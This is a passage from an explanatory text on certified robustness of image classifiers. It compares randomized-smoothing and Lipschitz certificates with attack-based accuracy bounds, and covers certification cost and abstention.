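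A better attack wouldn't always close the gap, because some of it comes from the proof. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and is wrong only in a narrow band centred on x, and 49% of the noisy copies of x fall in that band. The certificate uses p = 0.51 and gives a radius of 0.025σ. But moving away from x in either direction puts fewer copies in the band, so the majority vote is right everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

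An upper and a lower bound give a range for robust accuracy only if they apply to the same model. The strongest set of L2 attacks left I4, one of Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, with 31.3% accuracy at ε = 3, which is an upper bound on I4's robust accuracy. DRT's certified accuracy at that radius, 23.4%, is a lower bound for a different model. I4 has no proved lower bound above zero, so the two figures don't show that its robust accuracy is between 23% and 31%.

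A lower bound on one model's robustness can still settle a comparison if it is above another model's upper bound. The same attacks reduced the accuracy of I3, another of the newer networks, to 15.5%. DRT's lower bound is almost 8 points higher, a gap probably too large to be explained by different samples of test images. DRT is therefore very probably more robust than I3 at ε = 3, and no future attack can reverse that.

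### The cost of a certificate and what it covers

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, the full validation set would take over 1,500 hours, which agrees with the figure in *RRISE* (2026). This is why the samples contain only 500 images. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then uses a calibration step to turn its predictions into radii that hold with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), so a tester can easily certify all 50,000 images.

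Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. On unaltered images, Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.25 model took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and was right on 65% of images, but it abstained on 12% because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't make the wrong class win, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system keeps abstaining. A claim about a deployed system should therefore state how many copies it uses and whether an abstention counts as a failure.

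Each certificate from smoothing also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, or at most half a false certificate on average among 500 images. Cohen and colleagues calculated a stricter bound that allows for such errors, and it was almost identical to the simple count. Lipschitz certificates don't have this sampling error.

The proof for smoothing applies to the result of the vote, not to the underlying network. In Carlini and colleagues' defence, BEiT on its own is as easy to fool as any other undefended classifier, and a system that denoised and classified each image only once would have no certificate. Even 10,000 votes only approximate the ideal classifier g in the theorem, so the practical version sometimes has to abstain. A Lipschitz certificate, by contrast, applies directly to the network that gives the answer.
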